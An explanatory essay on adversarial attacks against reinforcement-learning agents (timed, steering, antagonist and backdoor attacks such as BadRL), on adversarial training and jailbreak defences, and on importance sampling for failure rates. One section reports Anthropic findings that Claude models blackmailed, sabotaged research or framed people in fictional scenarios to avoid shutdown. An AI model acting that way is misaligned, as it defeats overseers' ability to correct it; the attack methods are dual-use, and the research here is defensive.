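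In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the timed attack again in Breakout against four agents that scored between 356 and 427 without an attack. With full access to the agents' networks, FGSM at every step cut the scores to between 34 and 41, and the timed attack cut them to between 44 and 58. He, Yu and colleagues consider the smaller drop a weakness of the timed attack and attribute it to the difficulty of locating critical states, but the timed attack still did 93% to 99% as much damage as the constant attack.

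When the attacker had no access to the networks and had to compute the perturbations on a substitute agent, the order was reversed. FGSM left scores of 118 to 130, and the timed attack left 68 to 70. Difficulty locating critical states can't explain the reversal. The two attacks may also have differed in how they computed each perturbation, in which case we can learn little about timing from the comparison.

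Their own attack, the *advantage-based adversarial transformer*, uses a neural network to generate a perturbation at every step from the recent history of states, actions and earlier perturbations. It favours perturbations with a large estimated effect on future return. Under this attack, the Breakout agents scored 6 to 8 points when the attacker had full access and 20 to 28 when it did not. FGSM also perturbed every step but did less damage, so the number of perturbations is a poor measure of an attack's strength unless one also knows how effective each one is and how well they work together.

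### Steering an agent to a chosen state

The 2017 paper's other attack, the *enchanting attack*, is meant to lead the agent to a particular state some number of steps later. For a self-driving car, the target might be a collision with a certain obstacle.

The attacker first trains a model to predict future video frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions. At each step, the attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, and samples new sequences similar to those. After a few rounds, this gives a plan. The attacker perturbs the agent's observation to make the agent take the plan's first action, then checks the resulting state and plans again from there. Replanning helps because a perturbation may fail or the prediction may have been slightly wrong.

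The researchers generated targets automatically by saving the game, taking random actions for a while, and using the resulting state as the target. Then they restored the saved game and tried to steer the agent to that state. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The abstract includes the 70% figure but doesn't mention the other two games, Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate.

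This attack achieves impressive control, but it isn't sparse, because it perturbs every step on the way to the target. The targets were also arbitrary places that a few random moves could reach. Steering an agent into a disaster may be harder, because a well-trained agent has learned to avoid disasters and the path there may be long.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a threshold on the preference gap does not account for what happens after the strike. In their *critical point attack*, the attacker uses a learned model at each step to predict the state M steps ahead for every possible sequence of N consecutive forced actions. The attacker compares each predicted state with the one the agent would have reached undisturbed, and strikes only if the difference exceeds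 a threshold Δ.

The attacker has to define the difference for each task. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, Sun and colleagues used the car's distance from the centre of the track. They set N to 1 and M to 3, and tried 200 steering angles at every step. In one run, no angle at step 36 led to a large enough deviation, but one at step 64 would put the car in serious danger by step 67, so the attacker chose step 64.

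One strike from the critical point attack was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control. The timed attack needed about 80 strikes, or 20% of a 400-step episode, to do as much damage. Many of those strikes fell on a straight stretch, where the agent earned the most reward and strongly preferred some actions over others, but where mistakes did little harm. The critical point attack concentrated on the approach to a corner.

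In Pong and Breakout, two strikes were enough to keep the paddle from the ball, while the timed attack needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. These counts seem to cover a single ball or life, not a whole game, because Sun and colleagues give the timed attack's six strikes in Pong as 9.0% of the steps, which implies only about 67 steps. A game of Pong runs to 21 points, so at two strikes per point an attacker would need 42 to win them all. Sun and colleagues also compare their two strikes with the earlier figure of 25% of all steps, but the fair comparison is with the five or six strikes the timed attack needed in their own tests on these games, which were only 4.5% to 9% of steps.

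The attacker still applies a fixed threshold, Δ, but to a better quantity. Values of Δ between 9 and 56 worked well in Pong, and values between 23 and 43 worked well in Breakout. With a lower Δ, the attacker can waste strikes on small deviations, and with a higher one, it may never find a moment to strike. This is the same dilemma as choosing between a loss of 3 now and a loss of 10 later.

Sun and colleagues' second method, the *antagonist attack*, does not need a hand-written definition of danger. They trained a second agent, the antagonist, whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, the antagonist outputs a number that determines whether to strike and the action to force on the victim if it does. It needed three strikes in Pong and Breakout, one more than the critical point attack, because it had to learn by trial and error what that attack's designers had specified by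 hand.

They also tested the antagonist on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The antagonist needed one strike to cause a large drop in reward for the one-legged Hopper, two for an inverted pendulum, three for the two-legged Walker2d, and five for HalfCheetah. (The abstract says fewer than five.) By their estimate, each strike lasts one step of about 4 milliseconds, so five strikes disturb the robot for only 20 milliseconds in total.

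Part of the difference between the robots probably comes from the simulation rules. In the standard versions, an episode ends when Hopper, Walker2d or the pendulum falls over, and the robot loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so it can stumble and carry on. A single perturbation can therefore do much more damage when a fall ends the episode than when the system can recover.

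The antagonist receives the state of the game but not the number of strikes left, and a counter stops it after N strikes. It therefore can't become more selective when it has only one strike left, as the recursion requires. Sun and colleagues trained a separate antagonist for each budget from one to five strikes, which may partly make up for this because each can learn how selective to be on average.

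### How much is due to timing?

To measure how much timing contributes, one has to compare perturbations at chosen moments with the same number at random moments. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, using six simulated environments, including a sumo match between two humanoid robots and a car merging onto a highway. They trained a switch to replace the victim's action with a random one at the 20 to 40 states where doing so would reduce the victim's return the most.

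Without replacements, the victims failed in 39% to 65% of episodes. Random actions at randomly chosen states raised the failure rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The same number of random actions at the states picked by the switch raised it by 23 to 35 points. In the sumo match, for example, the failure rate was 65% without interference, 68% with random timing and 88% with chosen timing. This is strong evidence that timing matters, though these victims were already far from reliable.

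The switch is one part of their attack, ARCS. The attacker in ARCS is another participant, such as the opposing wrestler or a car that cuts in, and it can disturb the victim only by how it moves. The language model GPT-4o writes candidate reward functions for this attacker, and a second copy chooses the one that trains the best attacker. After four rounds of this, Jiang and colleagues train the attacker further with a bonus for causing large changes in the victim's actions through small changes in what the victim observes. The attacker gets the bonus only in the critical states.

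This last step raised the attacker's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 60% to 65% in the sumo match. The gain is much smaller than the 23 to 35 points from forcing random actions in critical states. Knowing the critical states evidently helps an attacker who can force an error there much more than one who can only try to provoke it.

An attacker can choose what to perturb as well as when. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a four-wheeled robot that must avoid hazards on the way to a goal. The robot still reached the goal when the attacker spread a perturbation evenly over its sensor readings, but it hit hazards and failed when the attacker concentrated the same perturbation on the readings from straight ahead.

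The paper's own attack, STAR, strikes at every step but learns which readings matter in each state. It changes those by up to three quarters of the permitted amount and the rest by one quarter. On a simulated four-legged robot called Aliengo, STAR reduced the average reward per step by 34%, compared with 28% for the best of nine alternatives and 1.5% for random noise. On another, ANYmal, the reward fell from 1.141 to 0.714, or by 37%. (The paper gives 45%, apparently because it divided the drop by Aliengo's normal reward.)

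ANYmal fell in 0.025% of control steps normally and in 0.746% under attack. At 100 steps per second, that is one fall every 40 seconds normally and one about every 1.3 seconds under attack. The perturbations also rose and fell in a regular rhythm, which the paper suggests may follow the robot's stride. If so, STAR learned to time its perturbations even though their number was not limited. Aliengo is a weaker test because it fell about every two seconds even without an attack, in 0.464% of steps.

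### Short windows and long memories

Attacks at scattered moments require the attacker to be able to interfere at any time. In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) argue that this is often unrealistic and that many of these attacks take too long to compute. Their attack, SequΛ, is limited to a few consecutive steps. On simulated robots in MuJoCo, it was as effective as attacks that could spread their perturbations out. They also found situations in which perturbing only isolated key moments did too little damage.

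A single window makes the timing problem far smaller. An episode of 1,000 steps has 996 windows of five consecutive steps, but about 8 trillion ways to place five strikes freely. The attacker makes one decision about timing, which is when to begin. (The critical point attack already works this way, since it forces its N actions in a row.)

One plausible reason such a severe restriction weakens the attack so little is that a robot that balances by constantly correcting itself can recover from one wrong movement, but not from several in a row. As with the speeding car, each error makes the next one more harmful. Where errors are independent, as with separate balls in Pong, five scattered perturbations should do more damage than five in a row.

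In some agents, the effects of a strike also persist in memory. An agent with a *world model* learns to predict how its surroundings will change, and it updates an internal estimate of the current situation with every new observation. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for attacks on such agents. It covers four agents of the Dreamer family, which use a world model to choose actions from camera images, on 20 robot-control tasks.

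The benchmark has five kinds of attack. Two target the agent's choice of action, one its estimate of future reward, one its internal state, and one the agreement between what its model predicted and what it then observes. The last three could do as much damage as the first two.

ARB4WM applies perturbations on fixed schedules: at every frame, at every nth frame, in the first half of the episode, or in the second half. Zhang and colleagues designed the first-half schedule to test whether an agent recovers once the attack stops, since a false belief formed early can affect later decisions. They found early or frequent perturbations especially harmful.

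This is a problem for any measure of criticality based only on the current action. A perturbation on the empty road might not change the car's next action, so the Q-value gap at that step would be zero. But it could still give the car a wrong belief about where the crossing is. The recursion and the performance difference lemma still hold for such an agent only if s includes the agent's memory as well as the state of the world. The attacker can then do damage by changing that memory, and the list of critical states may be quite different from one based on the car's position.

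Damage can last even longer if the attacker can tamper with training. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker alters training so that the agent behaves normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) inserts the trigger only in states where the attacker's chosen action would be much worse for the agent than the best one. It needed to tamper with 0.003% of training steps, compared with 0.025% for an earlier method.

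Under their timing rule, the attacker strikes if the loss is among the highest k% seen so far, so the threshold adjusts to the task automatically. But the threshold depends on past opportunities, unlike the recursion, which depends on future ones.

### What the attacker needs to know

The number of strikes makes some of these attacks look cheap, but it leaves out the preparation.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | How often |
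|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically timed | Camera image | The agent's network | About 25% of steps in the original tests |
| Enchanting | Camera image | The network and a video prediction model | Every step on the way to the target |
| Critical point | Observations | The network, a prediction model and a definition of danger | 1 or 2 steps |
| Antagonist | Observations | The network and long practice against the agent | 1 to 5 steps |
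| ARCS | Another participant's behaviour | The victim's observations and practice with control over its actions | Throughout the episode |
| STAR | Sensor readings | The network and practice against the agent | Every step |
| BadRL | Training data, then observations | A simulator and access to training | 0.003% of training steps |

Before the single strike in TORCS, for example, Sun and colleagues collected about 20 million frames to train their prediction models and 5 million to test them. For the Atari games, they predicted the contents of the console's memory, because the ball's position is easier to read there than from the screen. The antagonists for the MuJoCo robots trained for 8 million frames each.

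Jiang and colleagues describe ARCS as a black-box attack, in which the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the victim's network and can't alter the victim's observations or actions. But they find critical states by overriding the victim's actions. Their instructions to GPT-4o also allow the reward function to query the victim's policy for its action in a hypothetical state, although the three reward functions they print don't use this option. An attacker could do all this in private with a copy of the victim's software, but not when meeting the victim for the first time on a highway.

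Other work suggests that an attacker can succeed with less knowledge of the agent. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues trained models to predict an agent's next actions from a record of its behaviour, without any knowledge of its network or training. The predictions were highly accurate in a wide range of games, and an attacker could use them to decide when to strike. Finding the right perturbation without the network is harder. In the Breakout results, agents attacked with FGSM scored three to four times as many points when the attacker had to use a substitute for the agent's network as when it had the network itself.

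Attackers also need access to the observations. The usual assumption is that they can alter the image between the camera and the network, at a chosen step, and can compute the perturbation in time. An intruder with that much control over a car's computer could probably steer the car directly. The 2017 paper mentions paint on a traffic sign as a more practical attack, but paint stays in view for as long as the sign does, which is much closer to Krish and Rahmati's short window than to a single-frame attack.

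The usual reason for limiting the number of perturbations is that frequent ones are easier to detect. This is plausible, but neither the 2017 paper nor Sun and colleagues tested their attacks against a detector, and one perturbation that causes a violent swerve may be easier to notice than a hundred that cause small deviations.

These objections are much weaker when the attacker is a tester working for the system's developer. The tester has the network, the simulator and as much time as the budget allows, and doesn't need to hide. Whether or not a criminal could carry out a two-strike attack, it gives the tester a short, precise description of how the system can fail.

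### From simulators to machines

It is harder to say whether the system would fail in the same way outside the simulator. Attacks that look ahead depend on accurate predictions, and city traffic is much less predictable than a video game or TORCS. The enchanting attack became much less effective when a game contained a few random enemies. Even in TORCS, where the attacker's model had learned from the same simulator, the critical point attack was 81.5% accurate at predicting which strikes would cause a crash.

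The number of strikes also depends on how long a step lasts. According to Sun and colleagues, five steps take 20 milliseconds for the MuJoCo robots, while they take 50 milliseconds for the four-legged robots in the STAR experiments. Halving the length of every step may double the number of strikes an attack needs without making the machine safer. The share of an episode under attack isn't a reliable measure either, because it falls if the episode ends with a long uneventful stretch. Attacks would be easier to compare by the seconds of interference and the size of each perturbation.

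Real machines have inertia and protective layers that these simulations may leave out. A car's front wheels take time to turn, so a wrong steering command that lasts for one step might barely move the car. The software may also limit how fast the steering angle can change, or a separate emergency system may apply the brakes. But real sensors add noise and delays, which could make a machine easier to disrupt than its simulated version. The experiments described here all took place in games or simulators, and it is hard to know which effect is larger without testing the machine itself.

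He et al. found that the timed attack had little effect on agents trained against perturbations, so perturbation counts from ordinary agents may overstate how fragile a hardened agent would be.

A more basic limit is that the timed attack needs a list of separate actions to rank, whereas a steering angle or a joint movement can take any value in a range. To run the attack on TORCS, Sun and colleagues had to train a separate agent with only seven steering angles. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes a timed attack for continuous control and criticises the earlier timing rules for lacking a theoretical basis.

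### Why a successful attack is not a failure rate

Suppose one self-driving car crashes after a single wrong action at a crossing, and makes one at one crossing in a million. Another car crashes only after three wrong actions in a row, but each of its actions has a 10% chance of being wrong. An attacker needs one perturbation to crash the first car and three to crash the second. If the errors are independent, however, the second car crashes at one crossing in 1,000 without any attacker, 1,000 times as often as the first.

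The number of strikes shows how many errors it takes to make the system fail, but not how often those errors occur without an attack. Attackers also look for the most harmful perturbation, which ordinary disturbances rarely resemble. On Aliengo, for example, random noise did less than a twentieth of the damage that STAR did.

Ordinary disturbances can also be worse than independent noise, because they often last. If low sun blinds the second car's camera at one crossing in ten, and the car makes all its errors there, the three wrong actions tend to happen together. The chance of a crash could be as high as one in ten, instead of one in 1,000. An attack that finds the three errors is the same whether the car's ordinary errors are independent or happen together.

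## Does extra training on important states make a system safer?

The engineers who found the collision with the pedestrian in the grey coat can add that scene to the training data and train the car's software until it brakes in time. Researchers call training a system on cases designed to make it fail *adversarial training*. The engineers can also make errors at crossings count for more in training, without changing the data. Both methods usually improve performance on the cases they target, but it is much harder to show that the car then hits fewer pedestrians.

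### Making some errors count for more

Training adjusts a network to reduce its *training loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Each state normally counts in proportion to how often it comes up in the data, so training reduces something close to the expected number of errors, Σ n(s) × e(s). If the developer multiplies each state's term by c(s), the loss from an error in that state, training reduces the expected loss, Σ n(s) × e(s) × c(s).

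In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, the ten irreversible ones have 0.1% of the influence on ordinary training. With a weight of 100,000 each, they have 99%. That is the right priority, but the network then learns almost entirely from those ten examples, and it may memorise them without learning a rule that applies to other irreversible decisions. Weighting also doesn't help with critical states that are missing from the data.

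Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, used such a weight in WocaR-RL, a method for training agents to withstand small changes to their observations. The method starts by estimating how well the agent would do if an attacker perturbed every future step:

W(s, a) = E[ r + γ × min W(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The minimum is over the actions a′ that an attacker could cause in s′ by changing the observation within a fixed limit. The equation is much like the attacker's recursion with unlimited strikes. The exact set of such actions is hard to compute, so Liang and colleagues use a larger set guaranteed to contain it, which makes the estimate pessimistic. They learn W from data the agent has already collected, whereas some earlier methods had to train a separate attacker and so used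 about twice the resources.

WocaR-RL then trains the policy to prefer actions with a high W as well as a high ordinary return. Suppose one route home passes close to a bomb and another stays away from it. Both may earn the same return in normal conditions, but a small error on the first can be fatal, so its W is far lower.

WocaR-RL penalises the policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. It multiplies this penalty by a state weight, w(s), equal to the gap between the best and worst Q-values. Because that gap also counts terrible but unlikely actions, a better weight might use only the actions that the attacker can cause, which WocaR-RL already computes.

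Liang and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games against a learned attacker that could change each pixel by up to three grey levels out of 255. The earlier defences, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, train the network to give similar outputs for similar images, without giving some states more weight than others.

| Game | No defence, attacked | SA-DQN, attacked | RADIAL-DQN, attacked | WocaR-RL, attacked | WocaR-RL, no attack |
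|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.0 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| BankHeist | 102 | 489 | 508 | 754 | 1,220 |
| Freeway | 4.7 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 31.2 |
| RoadRunner | 203 | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 | 44,156 |

WocaR-RL had the highest score under attack in every game, but it still lost 81% of its normal score in RoadRunner. The state weight accounts for only part of its lead. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL did about as well as the earlier defences or better even without the weight. Adding the weight improved its results further, mainly against learned attackers, and also helped one of the earlier defences.

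Adversarial training may fit a system too closely to the attacker it trains against. In the same experiments, a Walker2d robot trained against a learned attacker kept a high reward under attack by hopping on one leg. Liang and colleagues suspect that it had adapted to that particular attacker. The robot trained with WocaR-RL lowered its body, which looks more like a general way to stay upright.

### Protection against the wrong change

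*STAR*, the attack on four-legged robots, can also be used for training. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers continued training both robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, while STAR perturbed their sensor readings. This also protected the robots against perturbations computed in other ways. Under a range of attacks, Aliengo's median reward stayed above 0.83, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 without the extra training. ANYmal's stayed above 1.0, while without the extra training it dropped below 0.95 under every attack except single-step FGSM.

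The paper doesn't show whether the retrained robots fell less often. It gives fall rates for the original robots under attack but only rewards for the retrained ones. Those rewards are a bonus for forward speed minus a penalty for motor effort, with no direct penalty for falling.

These defences all prepare a system for small, deliberately chosen errors in its observations. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on more natural changes, such as changing the brightness or contrast of the image, blurring it, or rotating it by a degree or two. The agents had been trained either normally or adversarially, using RADIAL or a version of SA-DQN. The normally trained agents were more robust over wide ranges of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. In one brightness range, the adversarially trained policy's performance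 collapsed almost completely, while the normally trained policy's performance barely fell.

Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training makes policies less robust than ordinary training does. The paper's other comparison, which uses one fixed setting for each of six changes in two games, gives less support for this. The ordinary agents lost at least 96% of their score in all twelve cases, so the adversarially trained agents had little room to do worse. The main difference was with blur in BankHeist, where the ordinary agent lost 98% of its score and the one trained with the SA-DQN method lost 0.3%.

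Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them protects against changes in fine detail at the expense of protection against broader changes. Blur, the exception, mostly affects fine detail, which is consistent with this explanation. WocaR-RL, which Korkmaz did not test, trains against the same kind of small pixel changes. Its state weight affects where the agent is protected, not what it is protected against, so a car trained this way may resist pixel noise at every crossing but still fail at one in low sun.

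### Injuries in stories

Reward measures performance in games and robotics, but a human has to judge many failures of language models. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple example of such a failure. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, rejects the sentence if it seems to describe a character being injured. An injury that the classifier lets through counts as a "catastrophe".

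Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on ordinary examples and then ran three rounds of attacks, retraining it on the results. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier failed to recognise. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those descriptions. In the third, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

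The final classifier was harder to fool. Contractors took 26 minutes on average to find a failure with the tool, up from 13 for the original classifier, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But the two classifiers did equally well on ordinary cases. Among 100,033 new story excerpts not selected for injuries, 2,447 described an injury, and each classifier missed two of those.

Ziegler and colleagues present this as evidence that the extra training did not harm ordinary performance. It doesn't show that the training improved ordinary performance either, because two misses are too few to show whether the true miss rate halved, doubled or stayed the same. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. The threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless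 excerpts, but human raters found the remaining text about as good as before. The original classifier, which had no adversarial training, benefited from the threshold just as much.

Four months later, Redwood Research, the group that ran the project, published a much more negative assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. It said the training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated the worst failures. One researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass.

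Redwood Research partly blames the training data. It had asked contractors to write sentences that contained an injury but got the lowest possible score from the classifier, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. The contractors also reused tricks that worked, because the researchers updated the classifier only once during the last round. Redwood Research suspects that the classifier mainly learned to recognise signs of these attacks. It doesn't consider the project proof that adversarial training fails, since a larger model with more frequent updates might have done better.

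### Overfitting to the attacked states

A model *overfits* when it learns patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. The clearest case in adversarial training comes from the board game Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. An earlier attacker had beaten KataGo in 97% of games by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a trap that amateurs can easily learn to avoid.

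KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the program stopped losing to that attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won up to 92% of games with a slight variation on the same trap. They also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it.

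The training helped somewhat. When KataGo ran 4,096 search passes before each move, the best new attacker against one retrained version won 65% of games, compared with 97% for the original attacker against the original program. But humans find the old and new traps about equally easy to avoid, so the program had evidently not learned what the traps have in common.

Larger models may overfit less. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers of many sizes against automated attacks. The larger ones needed fewer adversarial examples and often coped better with kinds of attack they had not trained on. At every size, attacks still succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing power. This advantage for attackers shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually need less computing power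 than attack.

Some defences also work well against attacks they were not trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. After training only on plainly worded harmful requests, the defence blocked 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when the training also included human-written jailbreaks and computer-optimised strings of text. This is encouraging, but the first retrained KataGo also looked safe until someone trained a new attacker against it.

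### Training on the reasons

Overfitting can happen without an attacker. Anthropic found that some of its Claude language models would use blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. The tests gave the model a strong goal and an opportunity to achieve it unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

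Training on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant turned down the unethical option, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's replies also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data of this kind. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

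A very different dataset worked better. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant does not face the dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data lowered misbehaviour on the original tests to about 1%, the same result as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. This model also did best overall in the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

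Most of the benefit of the advice data came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, slightly higher than after the first attempt at direct training. The content of the answers therefore seems to matter at least as much as making the training data look different from the test.

Training directly on scenarios like those in a test also makes the test a less reliable warning of misbehavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to a blackmail test, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this problem. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because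 the later models also differ in other ways.

### Fewer known failures, or fewer failures?

Suppose a system fails 100 times in a million uses. One common kind of failure accounts for 60 of these, and 1,000 rare kinds share the other 40 equally. A red team finds 20 of the rare kinds, and the developers retrain the system to eliminate all 20. On the red team's cases, the failure rate drops from 100% to zero. In ordinary use, it drops from 100 per million to 99.2. If the retraining also makes the common kind 2% more frequent, the system now fails 100.4 times in a million, slightly more often than before.

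The repair may still be worth making if the 20 kinds are deadly and the rest are trivial. It also stops an attacker who would have used one of those 20, at least until the attacker finds another kind.

Most of these studies measured performance under attack or on constructed cases, so their results provide little evidence about how often the system fails in ordinary use.

| Defence | What the researchers measured | Failure rate in ordinary use |
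|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | Average score with and without attacks | Not reported |
| Robots trained against STAR | Reward under attack | Not reported |
| Injury classifier | Time to find a failure, and misses on random excerpts | 2 misses in 2,447 before and after |
| Retrained Go programs | Win rates of old and new attackers | Not reported |
| Jailbreak defence | Share of attacks blocked | Not reported |
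| Training on ethical reasons | Misbehaviour in constructed scenarios and audits | Not reported |

The injury project shows why the last column has so few entries. At least two people labelled each of the 100,033 excerpts, and a third settled disagreements. Even so, the best and worst of the four classifiers compared differed by only one miss.

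## How can a test aimed at bad cases still give a true failure rate?

A test aimed at dangerous crossings produces more crashes than ordinary driving. A tester who knows how much more often each kind of crossing came up in the test than on the road can correct for this and recover the crash rate in ordinary driving. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*. It can require dozens of times less testing, but it can also give a rate that looks precise and is much too low.

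### What random testing costs

A random test of n trials estimates the failure rate as the number of failures divided by n. If the true failure rate is p, the standard error of the result (roughly its typical distance from p), as a fraction of p, is

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / np) ≈ 1 / √(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100,000 trials if the system fails once in 1,000 and about 100 billion if it fails once in a billion.

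If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). After 1/p trials, when the tester should expect one failure, there is still a 37% chance of having seen none. After 2/p trials, the chance is 13.5%. (An appendix by Uesato and colleagues mistakenly puts it above 50%.) The chance falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. This gives the *rule of three*: if n trials all succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

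To show that a car has fewer than one at-fault accident per 100 million miles, a company would therefore have to drive it for 300 million miles without one. One accident along the way would raise the bound to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 470 million miles. The rule also assumes that the system doesn't change during the test. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, point out that Google and Tesla kept updating their software during road tests, so the newest version had driven only some of the total miles.

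### Changing the odds and correcting for it

Let P(x) be the probability that case x comes up in use, and f(x) the probability that the system fails in it. The failure rate is then

p = Σ P(x) f(x)

The tester would rather draw cases from another distribution, the *proposal distribution* Q(x), in which risky cases are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

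p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

But the sum is now an average over cases drawn from Q. The ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the *importance weight* of the case. The tester draws n cases from Q, runs the system on each, adds up the weights of the cases in which it fails, and divides by n.

Suppose critical states make up 0.1% of cases in use, and the tester draws half of the trials from them. Critical states then come up 500 times as often as they do in use, so the tester gives each failure there a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The other cases come up about half as often as they do in use, so each failure there gets a weight of 1.998. If the system fails in 10% of critical states, 1,000 trials will include about 50 such failures. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives a rate of one in 10,000 for failures in critical states. This matches the true rate, which is 10% of 0.1%.

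The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that if the tester repeated the whole test many times, the average of the results would approach p. This requires only that every case in which the system can fail has some chance of coming up in the test, and even one chance in a trillion is enough.

### The best proposal

If the system either always fails in a given case or never does, the ideal proposal draws only the failing cases, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every trial then fails and every weight equals p, so a single trial gives p exactly. But a tester who could construct this proposal would already know p and every way the system can fail.

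Most systems are less predictable. The same car may hit a pedestrian on one run through a crossing and stop in time on the next. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, worked out the best proposal for this situation. The variance of one weighted trial is

Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x) − p²

It is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), and it can reach zero only if the outcome of each case is certain.

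It isn't obvious why the tester should use the square root and not f itself. Consider all the proposals of the form P(x) f(x)^α. Random testing has α = 0, and drawing cases in proportion to their chance of failure has α = 1. For any α, the first term of the variance becomes

E[f^α] × E[f^(1−α)]

where E is the average over cases as they occur in use. Swapping α and 1 − α leaves this product unchanged. So if every case has some chance of failing, drawing cases in proportion to that chance has exactly the same variance as random testing! The minimum is halfway between, at α = ½. With α = 1, the tester neglects the safer cases so much that a rare failure among them gets an enormous weight.

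The tester doesn't know f in advance, so Chen and Choe split the test into two stages. The tester estimates f from the first trials, then uses the estimate to choose the rest. If a simple formula describes f well, the best size for the first stage grows as the total number of trials to the power of two thirds, so a test with 1,000 times as many trials should have a first stage 100 times larger. Their case study was a wind turbine. Simulating ten minutes of its operation takes about a minute on an ordinary computer, so simulating a 50-year life once would take about five years.

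### A thousandth of the cases

Take the same system, which fails in 10% of the critical states that make up 0.1% of its cases, and suppose it fails once in a million in the rest. Its overall failure rate is

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 1.01 in 10,000

Random testing needs about 990,000 trials to estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%. Only about 990 of those trials will involve critical states, although these states account for 99% of the failures.

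A tester who can tell the two groups apart can decide how many trials each one gets. The best split gives each group trials in proportion to its share of cases times √(f(1 − f)), the standard deviation of a single outcome. (The extra factor of 1 − f appears because the tester fixes the number of trials in each group instead of leaving it to chance.) For critical states this product is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, and for the rest it is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The critical states get 23% of the trials, and the test needs about 16,500 trials in total, one sixtieth as many as random testing.

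The test uses 77% of its trials, about 12,700, on cases that almost never fail. In 98.7% of such tests, none of these trials will fail, and the estimate will be about 1% too low on average. In the other 1.3%, a single failure among them will push the estimate up by almost 80%. The 10% standard error combines both outcomes.

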